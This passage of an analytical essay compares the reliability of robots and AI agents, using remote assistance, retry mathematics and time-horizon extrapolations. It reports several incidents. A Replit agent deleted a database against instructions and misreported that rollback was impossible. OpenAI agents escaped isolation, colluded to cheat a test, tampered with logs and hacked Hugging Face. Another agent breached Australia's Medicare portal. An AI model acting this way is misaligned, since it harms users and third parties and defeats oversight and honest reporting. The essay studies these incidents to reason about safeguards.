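Other kinds of help were delayed as well. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and spent most of one 53-minute call on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency workers also left their normal duties to move Waymo cars themselves. SFMTA found at least four such incidents, while Waymo counted two.

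Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. According to SFMTA, Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m. and most reports of trouble came between 6 and 8 p.m., so stopping new rides did not quickly clear the streets.

Waymo has since changed the software. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now notify its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals do not need to call a person for help. This is probably a better solution than hiring hundreds of people to handle another blackout.

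But it also removes a human check. Waymo told KQED that the 7,000 crossings passed without incident. If the crossings were independent, the 3/*n* rule supports an incident rate below about one in 2,300, but only for a system in which human agents had confirmed some of the crossings.

The change also addresses only one cause of many cars needing help at once. An earthquake could block many roads, and a phone network failure could cut the cars off from their helpers. SFMTA wants companies to prepare emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test them with the city. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. This limits how many cars can call at once, but only if Zoox acts before the surge.

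Large fleets need fewer remote helpers per machine in normal operation because the helpers can share the work. But they also put more identical machines on the same streets, so one unexpected event can make more of them call for help at once. An operator that staffs for the average number of requests therefore risks having too few helpers in a rare emergency.

### Help for software agents

People help language-model agents in similar ways. An agent may request approval before it deletes a file or sends a payment, or it may hand back an unfinished task with an explanation. A person may also supervise the agent as it works and redirect it when it goes wrong.

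Waiting usually does less harm in software. An agent that pauses for an hour before changing a database might frustrate a customer, but it doesn't block an ambulance as a stopped car can. A human helper can also answer several agents' requests together at a convenient time. But understanding a request may take much longer than looking at a picture of a closed lane, because the helper may need to read hours of the agent's work.

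Approval requests can also become so common that people stop reading them. If an agent asks 50 times in a morning and 49 requests are harmless, a tired user may approve the harmful one too. Asking only about actions that are hard to reverse would reduce the number of requests, provided the agent or the software around it can recognize those actions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rare measurement of how much human help agents receive in daily work. OpenAI estimated how long a person would need for tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. Success rates rose across several levels of difficulty between January and July, but OpenAI says agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks.

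Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that these tasks "required" an intervention. OpenAI's figure shows only that one took place, and some researchers may have stepped in because they changed their minds or wanted to save time. But the figure covers only successful tasks, so it omits those where the agent failed despite an intervention. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded the uncertain ones.

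An agent can save a lot of time even if people intervene often. If a researcher spends 20 minutes helping with a task that would have taken six hours, the help takes less than 6% of that time. But the researcher could save nothing if each intervention required reconstructing everything the agent had done. OpenAI does not say how long the interventions lasted, so its figure does not show which case is more typical.

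OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That is far below Waymo's 43 cars per remote agent, but the two figures measure different things, since OpenAI's researchers were also doing their own work and chose how many agents to run. Still, the comparison suggests that closely supervising varied tasks is still very different from answering occasional questions for a large fleet.

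### Whether a stronger model can replace the helper

A robot that runs a small model could call a larger model instead of a person. Nishio (2026) tried this in simulation in *VLA Handover*. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, ran on the robot, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 ran on a server. A separate program checked for situations unlike those in successful runs and for signs that the small model was unsure what to do. When both warnings were strong enough, the arm returned to its starting position and π0.5 took over for the rest of the attempt.

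On one set of ten object-handling tasks, SmolVLA succeeded in 83.8% of 500 attempts on its own and in 94.4% with help from the larger model. Chance cannot plausibly explain that gain. Each assisted attempt continued from a saved point in the unassisted run, so Nishio could compare the two directly. Handing over to the larger model turned 53 of SmolVLA's 81 failures into successes and caused no new failures.

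As with human staff, the number of robots one server can support depends on how often they need it. One server could support about two robots if π0.5 controlled them all the time, but about twelve if they called π0.5 only when needed. Those are averages, and Nishio notes that the load at a given moment can be higher. A company could rent more servers during a surge much faster than it could train more people, but it would have to arrange the extra capacity in advance.

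Sun, Li and Tian (2026), in *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation*, paired a stronger robot model with a stronger helper. Their simulated robot used π0.5 and called GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, when a small added network predicted trouble. The combination succeeded in 195 of 200 attempts, compared with 191 for π0.5 alone. If the two systems were equally good, a gap of four or more in either direction would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take about 1,320 attempts with each system.

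Astra's actions probably account for only one or two of the four extra successes. Astra took control in just 13 attempts, eight of which succeeded. When Sun and colleagues let π0.5 continue by itself from the same 13 points, five times each, it succeeded in 33 of 65 trials. At that rate, it would have completed six or seven of the 13 attempts without help.

Many of the calls were unnecessary. The robots consulted Astra in 61 attempts, and in 48 of them Astra simply returned control. The consultations slowed the robots from about eight movements a second to an average of fewer than three across all attempts. That speed might be acceptable for folding laundry but not for catching a falling jar.

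These experiments give reasonable evidence that a better model can help a much weaker one succeed at short simulated tasks, but little evidence that it can cut failures tenfold for a model that already succeeds more than 95% of the time. A human helper may also have knowledge that both models lack.

Help can also come too late. On Nishio's longest tasks, π0.5 succeeded 93.2% of the time when it was in control from the start, but only 49% of the time when it took over from SmolVLA. With this help, SmolVLA succeeded 63.6% of the time overall. When a helper takes over, there may be too little time left, or the robot may already have dropped an object where its gripper cannot reach.

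## Which failures can be undone

It is more useful to classify failures by whether anyone notices them and whether anyone can reverse them than by whether a physical robot or a digital agent caused them. Even a robot's physical failures differ in how easily they can be reversed. When an object rolls out of the gripper's reach, a person nearby can pick it up in seconds, but if the object is a glass jar that broke when it fell, nobody can restore it.

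| | Someone can reverse it | Nobody can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices at once | A robot drops a shirt. An agent's code fails a test on a developer's machine. | A robot drops a glass jar. An agent emails a customer's file to a stranger, who writes back. |
| Nobody notices at once | A robot puts the wrong book in a bag that is still in the warehouse. An agent saves the wrong fare in a booking. | A robot overtightens a bolt, and the part cracks a year later. An agent copies private records, and nobody reads the logs for months. |

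A failure is recoverable if someone notices it and can undo it or retry with little loss. Of these examples, only the dropped shirt and the failed test qualify as described. The wrong book could also qualify if a packer finds it before the truck leaves. Noticing failures sooner makes more of them reversible. For example, an airline that keeps backups for 30 days can restore a damaged booking on day 29 but not on day 31.

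### How far retries can go

With a perfect check after each attempt, allowing up to three independent attempts raises a 90% success rate to 99.9%. The retries add little work, because the average task takes only 1.11 attempts.

Most checks miss something. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *v* the share of wrong results that the check passes, and assume that it passes every correct result. Each attempt then ends in a correct result, an unnoticed error or another try. If the system can retry without limit, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

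(1 − *p*)*v* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*v*).

With *p* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.1, the share of accepted results that are wrong is 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%. More attempts cannot reduce this share, because the system retries only after the check rejects a result. To reduce it to one in 10,000, the check could pass no more than about one in 1,100 wrong results, so it would have to catch about 99.9% of them.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) raises this problem for language models. A model could in principle keep producing solutions until one is correct, but for coding and reasoning, developers usually have only imperfect checks, such as automatic tests of parts of a program or another language model acting as a judge. This affects a weak model more than a strong one. If the weak model succeeds half the time and the check passes one wrong result in ten, about 9% of its accepted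 results are wrong.

Physical damage also limits how much retries can help. Suppose a robot notices every missed grasp, but one miss in ten breaks the item. If it retries until it either succeeds or breaks the item, it will break 1.1% of the items. This comes from the same formula, with *v* as the share of failures that do lasting damage. For both robots and software, the limit depends on how many failures go unnoticed or cannot be undone.

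### When attempts fail together

Suppose instead that a system still succeeds in 90% of attempts on average, but half its failures come from the 5% of tasks it can never do. With a perfect check, three attempts now raise its success rate to 95% instead of 99.9%, and a hundred attempts would do no better.

Persistence does harm when the check is imperfect, because every result on an impossible task is wrong, and a system that keeps trying will eventually produce one that passes. The table gives percentages of all tasks, again on the assumption that the check passes one wrong result in ten.

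| Attempts allowed | Errors accepted if attempts are independent | Errors accepted if 5% of tasks are impossible | Tasks left for a person if 5% are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Unlimited | 1.1% | 5.5% | 0% |

A company that stops the system after three attempts and hands the unfinished tasks to a person accepts about a third as many errors as one that lets the system continue. It must pay for that person's time, but it knows which tasks the system didn't finish.

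Better models do not automatically prevent wrong answers from passing a check. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models' wrong answers pass a fixed check more often, and recommends measuring the check's error rate again whenever the model changes. If a new model raised the success rate from 90% to 95% but doubled the share of wrong results that pass, from 10% to 20%, the share of accepted results that are wrong would fall only from 1.10% to 1.04%.

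It also warns that adding judges can make them more likely to accept a wrong answer when they share a blind spot. If each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of five will accept it 68% of the time.

### Damage, injury and stopping safely

After many physical failures, a robot cannot try the task again. A bad grasp may tear a bag, a fall may bend a joint, and every extra attempt adds wear. Someone also has to reset the scene, which is one reason engineers are slow to collect examples of rare failures.

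The worst failures hurt people. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 deaths involving robots in American workplaces from 1992 to 2017. In most cases, a stationary robot struck a worker while operating under its own power, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. We can't infer much from these deaths about how often a humanoid with a learned policy would injure someone. But they do show a weakness of fencing off factory robots, because someone eventually has to go inside the fence to repair the machine.

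Factories use emergency stops to keep a failure from getting worse. If a robot arm is bolted to the floor, the stop can cut its power and lock its joints. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing, so cutting its power may make it fall on the person who pressed the button. It could crouch before switching off, but that takes time and relies on the same motors and computers that may have caused the failure. A wheeled robot usually stays upright when its power is cut.

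Driverless cars can also make matters worse while trying to reach a safe position. In the October 2023 accident that led Cruise to stop its driverless service, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The following month, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software across its fleet so that the cars would stay still after a similar collision, though this could not undo the woman's injuries.

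### A deleted database that came back

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had told it not to change anything, but it deleted his production database, which held live data. The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, was impossible.

Lemkin tried a rollback anyway. He posted that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work" (reproduced in LatestLY). According to SFist (2025), Replit later confirmed that a backup had restored the database and blamed the agent's reply on hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible but false statements. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered databases.

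Vanlightly writes in an essay on cleaning up after AI errors that Lemkin got his data back. But a rollback does not always recover everything, because it discards all changes made after the saved point, according to Replit's documentation. A customer record added between the last save and a deletion would also be lost.

The false reply could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. A user who believed it might have abandoned the project and let the backups expire. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source of advice on whether the mistake can be undone, so users need another way to find out.

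Vanlightly also describes how, a few days later, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted files belonging to someone who was only trying it out. Replit's service saved earlier versions of its customers' work, but an ordinary folder on a computer may have no backup unless its owner made one.

### Agents acting outside their permission

Lemkin's agent made a false claim about the rollback, which was an ordinary mistake in something it was allowed to do. Deleting the database was a different kind of failure because the agent did not have permission to do it. Better performance at permitted tasks will not necessarily make unauthorized actions less common, and a more capable agent can do more damage when it takes them.

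In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were failing an internal test of hacking skills escaped their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this, but they were very good at it. Greenblatt (2026), of the research group Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 joined the attack.

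OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents obtained limited private data and credentials, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face could repair part of the damage. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. But replacing credentials doesn't retrieve files already copied, and taking down a public dataset doesn't delete copies people have downloaded.

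Noticing a failure helps only if someone who understands it and can stop the work hears about it. People at OpenAI noticed some of the trouble in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, security staff repaired a service that the agents had overloaded, and the repair happened to erase the board. The staff who led that response did not know what the board was, so testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another. OpenAI discovered its agents' role only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

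The incident also shows what can happen when agents keep trying tasks they cannot do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Greenblatt reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, partly by attempting to tamper with logs. The formula for retries assumes that the check always passes the same share of wrong results, but that share will rise if agents learn to look for errors the check misses.

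These findings come from a short investigation, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI has also corrected its own version of events. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company later reported limited use of four accounts on other outside services.

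The rate of unauthorized actions should be measured separately from other failures. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT customers could make its models more than a hundred times less likely to break into systems during the hacking test. That would add two nines of reliability without retraining, although OpenAI wrote this evaluation after the incident and ran it on its own models.

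The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. The Hugging Face incident was therefore not an isolated case, but we can't calculate how often such failures occur because nobody has published the number of runs in which they could have happened.

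### A breach that nobody noticed

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The agent had been researching medical spending and had failed to get non-public data from a different government agency. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) dates the breach to 19 June, local time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing past runs. The team emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

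The email went to an address for tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later and did not confirm the weakness in the portal until 15 September. The government had not discovered the breach itself, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The agent copied non-public statistics and internal files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information, or deleted any data. The harm may therefore have been small, but other intruders could have used the same weakness during the 83-day delay. Closing the weakness in September would not have recovered anything they took.

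Detection can get much faster. OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, credited new real-time monitoring, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Australia plans to make such reports compulsory. Jose's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the country's parliament they would welcome this and acknowledged that notification was currently voluntary.

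Very low failure rates are not very reassuring when failures are this serious. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of runs, and Infobae reports at least four intrusions into Australian government sites. Four intrusions in a billion runs would be one in 250 million, a success rate above 99.999999%, yet the Medicare breach alone prompted a government review. The failure rate could be much higher among agents with internet access, because many of the runs may have had no way to reach a government website.

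### What safeguards cost

A backup can undo a deletion but not a leak, and only if the agent cannot delete the backup too. If a company copies its database every hour, restoring the latest copy can lose up to an hour of work, and customers may have to wait until the database is restored.

A staged release limits how many people a new fault can affect. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a day, and an update makes it fail on one task in 10,000. The update will cause about 100 failures a day if every customer gets it, but only about one if 1% of customers do. With the smaller release, the company needs three days, or 30,000 tasks, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which delays every update by three days for the other customers. A fault that affects one task in a million would take 300 days to find this way. Few companies would wait that long, so they need another safeguard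 for the rarest faults.

Developers can also let an agent work on a copy of a system instead of the real one. Fortune (2025) reports that after Lemkin's database disappeared, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also added a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes without risking live code. Someone still has to move the finished work to the real system, and faults may appear only there.

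Isolation also conflicts with usefulness. OpenAI let its isolated computers reach a shared service so that agents could install software, and the agents escaped through it. Closing every such connection would have made escape harder, but also ruled out tasks that needed the software.

Limited permissions involve a similar tradeoff. An agent that can read a database but not write to it can't delete the records, but it can't correct a misspelled name either. A research agent that can open only approved websites would not have accessed the Medicare portal, but it would miss useful sources that nobody had thought to approve. A company could hold each message or payment for ten minutes so that someone can cancel it, or require a person to approve it. Both options also delay the harmless ones.

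OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes plans for tighter network limits, more confined computers and closer monitoring. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its controls and says the whole effort came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". A company with less money might choose to keep its agents off the internet.

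Robots have similar safeguards. A packing station can weigh each bag before sealing it, hold finished bags before loading them, and slow the arm when people are near. These measures catch errors or make them less harmful, but they also mean the robot packs fewer orders an hour.

### How much of the lesson is physical

Physical harm explains part of the roboticists' lesson, because an injury to a pedestrian cannot be undone. When most of an agent's failures can be undone, as with well-tested code on an isolated machine, retries can make a 90% success rate good enough. Raising the agent's own reliability to 99.9% or 99.99% is still just as hard, but some jobs do not require it.

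The lesson does apply to agents that send messages, publish files, move money or handle private records, because some of their failures are as hard to undo as a broken jar. Not all robots need extreme reliability, however. A towel-folding robot rarely makes a mistake that a second attempt can't fix, so it may not need to be as reliable as a software agent with access to medical files.

An agent may also need to be more reliable for some actions than for others. An airline could let an agent search for flights with a 90% success rate, because a passenger who sees flights to the wrong city can ask again. The airline should require a much higher success rate before letting the agent send passport details to anyone. If the airline knows only that an agent completed 95% of its tasks in a test, it cannot tell whether the other 5% were failed searches or leaked passport details.

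## How reliable agents are and how fast that changes

An average success rate doesn't show how an agent's failures are spread across tasks or how much harm they do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured both separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and the study is the main evidence for their claim that reliability lags behind capability. They borrowed their approach from fields such as aviation, where the US regulator aims for at most one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. They divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures.

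| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of its success rate an agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success, whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and a score that combines the two |
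| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1. For a task that succeeds in a share *p* of runs, the consistency of outcomes is

(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that completes a task in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. An agent that succeeds in three of the five scores 0.04. Each robustness measure is the success rate under a disturbance divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% when someone rewords its instructions therefore scores 0.75.

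The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran the models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and on τ-bench, the customer-service test for which Yao and colleagues devised pass^k in 2024. Other researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

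Success rates rose substantially over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

Progress was uneven across the measures. Recent models' confidence matches their success rate much better than older models' does, and recent models break fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when the researchers merely rephrased a request. Newer models were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the latest did worse.

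Consistency improved least. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, which left a wide gap between pass@k (at least one of k runs succeeds) and pass^k (all k runs succeed). Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Current models show the same gap on Li and colleagues' business tasks.

However, the consistency formula can make progress look like decline. If an old model always fails a task and a new one completes it in three runs out of five, the success rate rises from zero to 60%, but the consistency score falls from 1 to 0.04. Some of the gap between capability and reliability may therefore come from models starting to solve hard tasks. Pass^k avoids this problem because it cannot drop when an agent starts to succeed at a task it used to always fail.

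The predictability score errs in the other direction. An agent that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% scores 0.91. The second agent scores higher even though both report their average success rate accurately and neither can identify which tasks it will fail.

The tests are also too small to confirm high success rates. On τ-bench, each agent made 130 ordinary runs. Even if all of them had been independent and successful, they would support a success rate of only about 97.7%.

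### Measuring agents by the length of their tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate. Skilled people did timed software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and agents then attempted the same tasks about six times each. METR fits a curve to each agent's success rate against the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

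A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so an agent may do much better or worse on individual ones. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

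In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours". Its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. A manager who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time could therefore give it tasks at most a fifth as long as a manager who accepts a 50% success rate.

METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the 228 tasks it was using, only 31 of which take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). An agent that solves most of the longest tasks fails too few of them to show where its limit is. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated 12 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

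METR has since added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate. The same report gives a doubling time for task length of about 3.6 months, slightly shorter than the four months in earlier estimates.

### What a constant failure rate predicts

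METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Anyone estimating it has to extrapolate from the measurements at 50% and 80%.

The simplest way is to use the constant failure rate that Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, with time counted in human working time. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

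2^(−*t*/*h*).

Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. The longest task an agent can complete with probability *p* is

*h* · ln *p* / ln 0.5.

For *p* = 0.8, this is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The prediction is easy to check, because METR measures both.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
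| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | about 1.2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours |

All three models did worse on shorter tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. Ord considered the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be within the margin of error, but the gaps for the two later models are larger.

Some of the mismatch may come from the curve METR fitted. METR (2026) tested how fragile the fit was by redoing it as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this raised the model's success rate, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled, because a few surprising failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve. Fitting other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. An increase that large would put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 6.2 hours,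 longer than the constant-rate prediction.

### Three curves through the same measurements

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use when a risk rises or falls over time. It adds one number, *k*, to Ord's formula:

2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. METR's own curve is

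1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* controls how steeply success falls with task length. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven models, so the data give little reason to prefer either.

The table extends all three curves from a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The Weibull curve and METR's curve also pass through Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, which requires *k* = 0.69 and *β* = 0.84.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve | Weibull curve |
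|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 99.99% | 8 seconds | 1 second | 0.2 seconds |

An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person two days might therefore reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take between two and 14 minutes. The bottom row has little practical meaning, because hardly any useful task takes a person only one second.

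The estimates can differ much more when analysts fit the curves to all the data instead of two points. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts Hamilton's argument against a constant hazard rate and notes that the Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that it would take at least 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at very low failure rates. A full METR evaluation has about 1,000 runs, and even a perfect score would support a success rate of only about 99.7%.

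Ord took *k* below 1 to mean that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on, but Zhao disputes this. Repeated runs can also test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, an agent is as likely to fail at least once in four runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a four-hour task. The task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs should then be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon.

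Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs in which this four-run horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. An agent that succeeds on one run is therefore more likely to succeed on the next than a constant failure rate would suggest. Zhao's own estimates for five leading models in METR's older data are evidence against a constant or falling risk. That evidence disappears in newer data when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed completing, so a falling risk remains possible.

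### How long another nine would take

These curves disagree about how reliable agents are now, but they agree better about how fast reliability should improve. For a task much shorter than the 50% horizon, the failure rate under Ord's model is approximately

0.69 · *t* / *h*.

Cutting the failure rate tenfold on tasks of the same length requires the horizon *h* to grow tenfold, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, each additional nine of reliability takes about 13 months. In a 2025 paper, Ord estimated two years per nine because METR's doubling time was then seven months.

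Under the Weibull curve, *h* has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/*k*), and under METR's curve by about 10^(1/*β*). The last column of the table below shows how long an agent starting from Mythos Preview's horizons would take to reach a 99.99% success rate on a one-hour task. Under these curves, its current success rate on such a task is 90% to 96%.

| Curve | Growth in horizon for each nine | Time for each nine | Time to 99.99% on a one-hour task |
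|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 10 times | 13 months | 2.9 years |
| METR's curve | 15 times | 16 months | 3.9 years |
| Weibull curve | 28 times | 19 months | 4.8 years |

Even the slowest of these estimates is about six times as fast as the ten years per nine that Brooks expects for robots. Karpathy's guess for Tesla works out to 20 to 30 months per nine, only a little slower than the Weibull estimate.

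The calculation assumes that the curve keeps its shape as the horizon grows. This assumption has some support. Ord notes that *k* has changed little as models have improved, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. But Brooks's estimate applies to technologies that already succeed 99.9% of the time, and nobody has measured how fast agents improve at that level.

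### What could break the extrapolation

Very rare failures may not depend on task length. An agent might misread an instruction once in 200 tasks, whether the task takes a person ten seconds or ten hours. METR tried a curve that allows for this by capping success at 99.5%, and it predicted new results about as well as the standard curve. If such a cap exists and stays in place, the time horizon could keep doubling without the agent ever reaching 99.9% reliability. METR chose the cap with human reliability in mind, since some research suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Developers might raise an agent's cap with automatic checks and retries, but the time horizon does not show whether they have.

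Faults in a test also matter more as agents improve. If 1% of tasks have a wrong answer key, a perfect agent scores 99%, and its developers may waste time looking for a weakness it does not have. Nearly half the airline tasks in τ-bench had errors, which mattered less when agents were failing most of the test.

Cheating, by contrast, makes agents look more reliable than they are. METR flags suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several people then review them. If they missed one cheat in every hundred runs, a 50% success rate would hardly change, but a true 98% would appear to be 99%, hiding half the failures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days looking for ways to fool a scoring program, so reviewers cannot assume that missed cheats will stay rare.

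Real work is also less tidy than the tests. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges. In the tests, a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require the agent to use a limited resource efficiently, and few penalize a single mistake. The last difference matters particularly for reliability, because agents' success rates may fall on work where errors are permanent, even if the tasks are not longer or harder.

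METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Agents with week-long horizons on software tasks have not reached 90% reliability, the first nine, on work like this, so the time needed to add later nines is not yet the problem.

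### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work suggest much slower progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam pointed out that, without human intervention, OpenAI's agents completed only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon on research tasks overall was about 15 minutes from January to July, and Naam says July's results were similar to those for the whole period. If the failure rate were constant, the 99% horizon would be about 40 seconds.

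In November, Naam published newer figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

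Measurement methods explain some of the difference in level. METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction would leave about a threefold gap at OpenAI. OpenAI's measure is also stricter in one respect, because a task does not count as unaided if a researcher stepped in, even just to save time.

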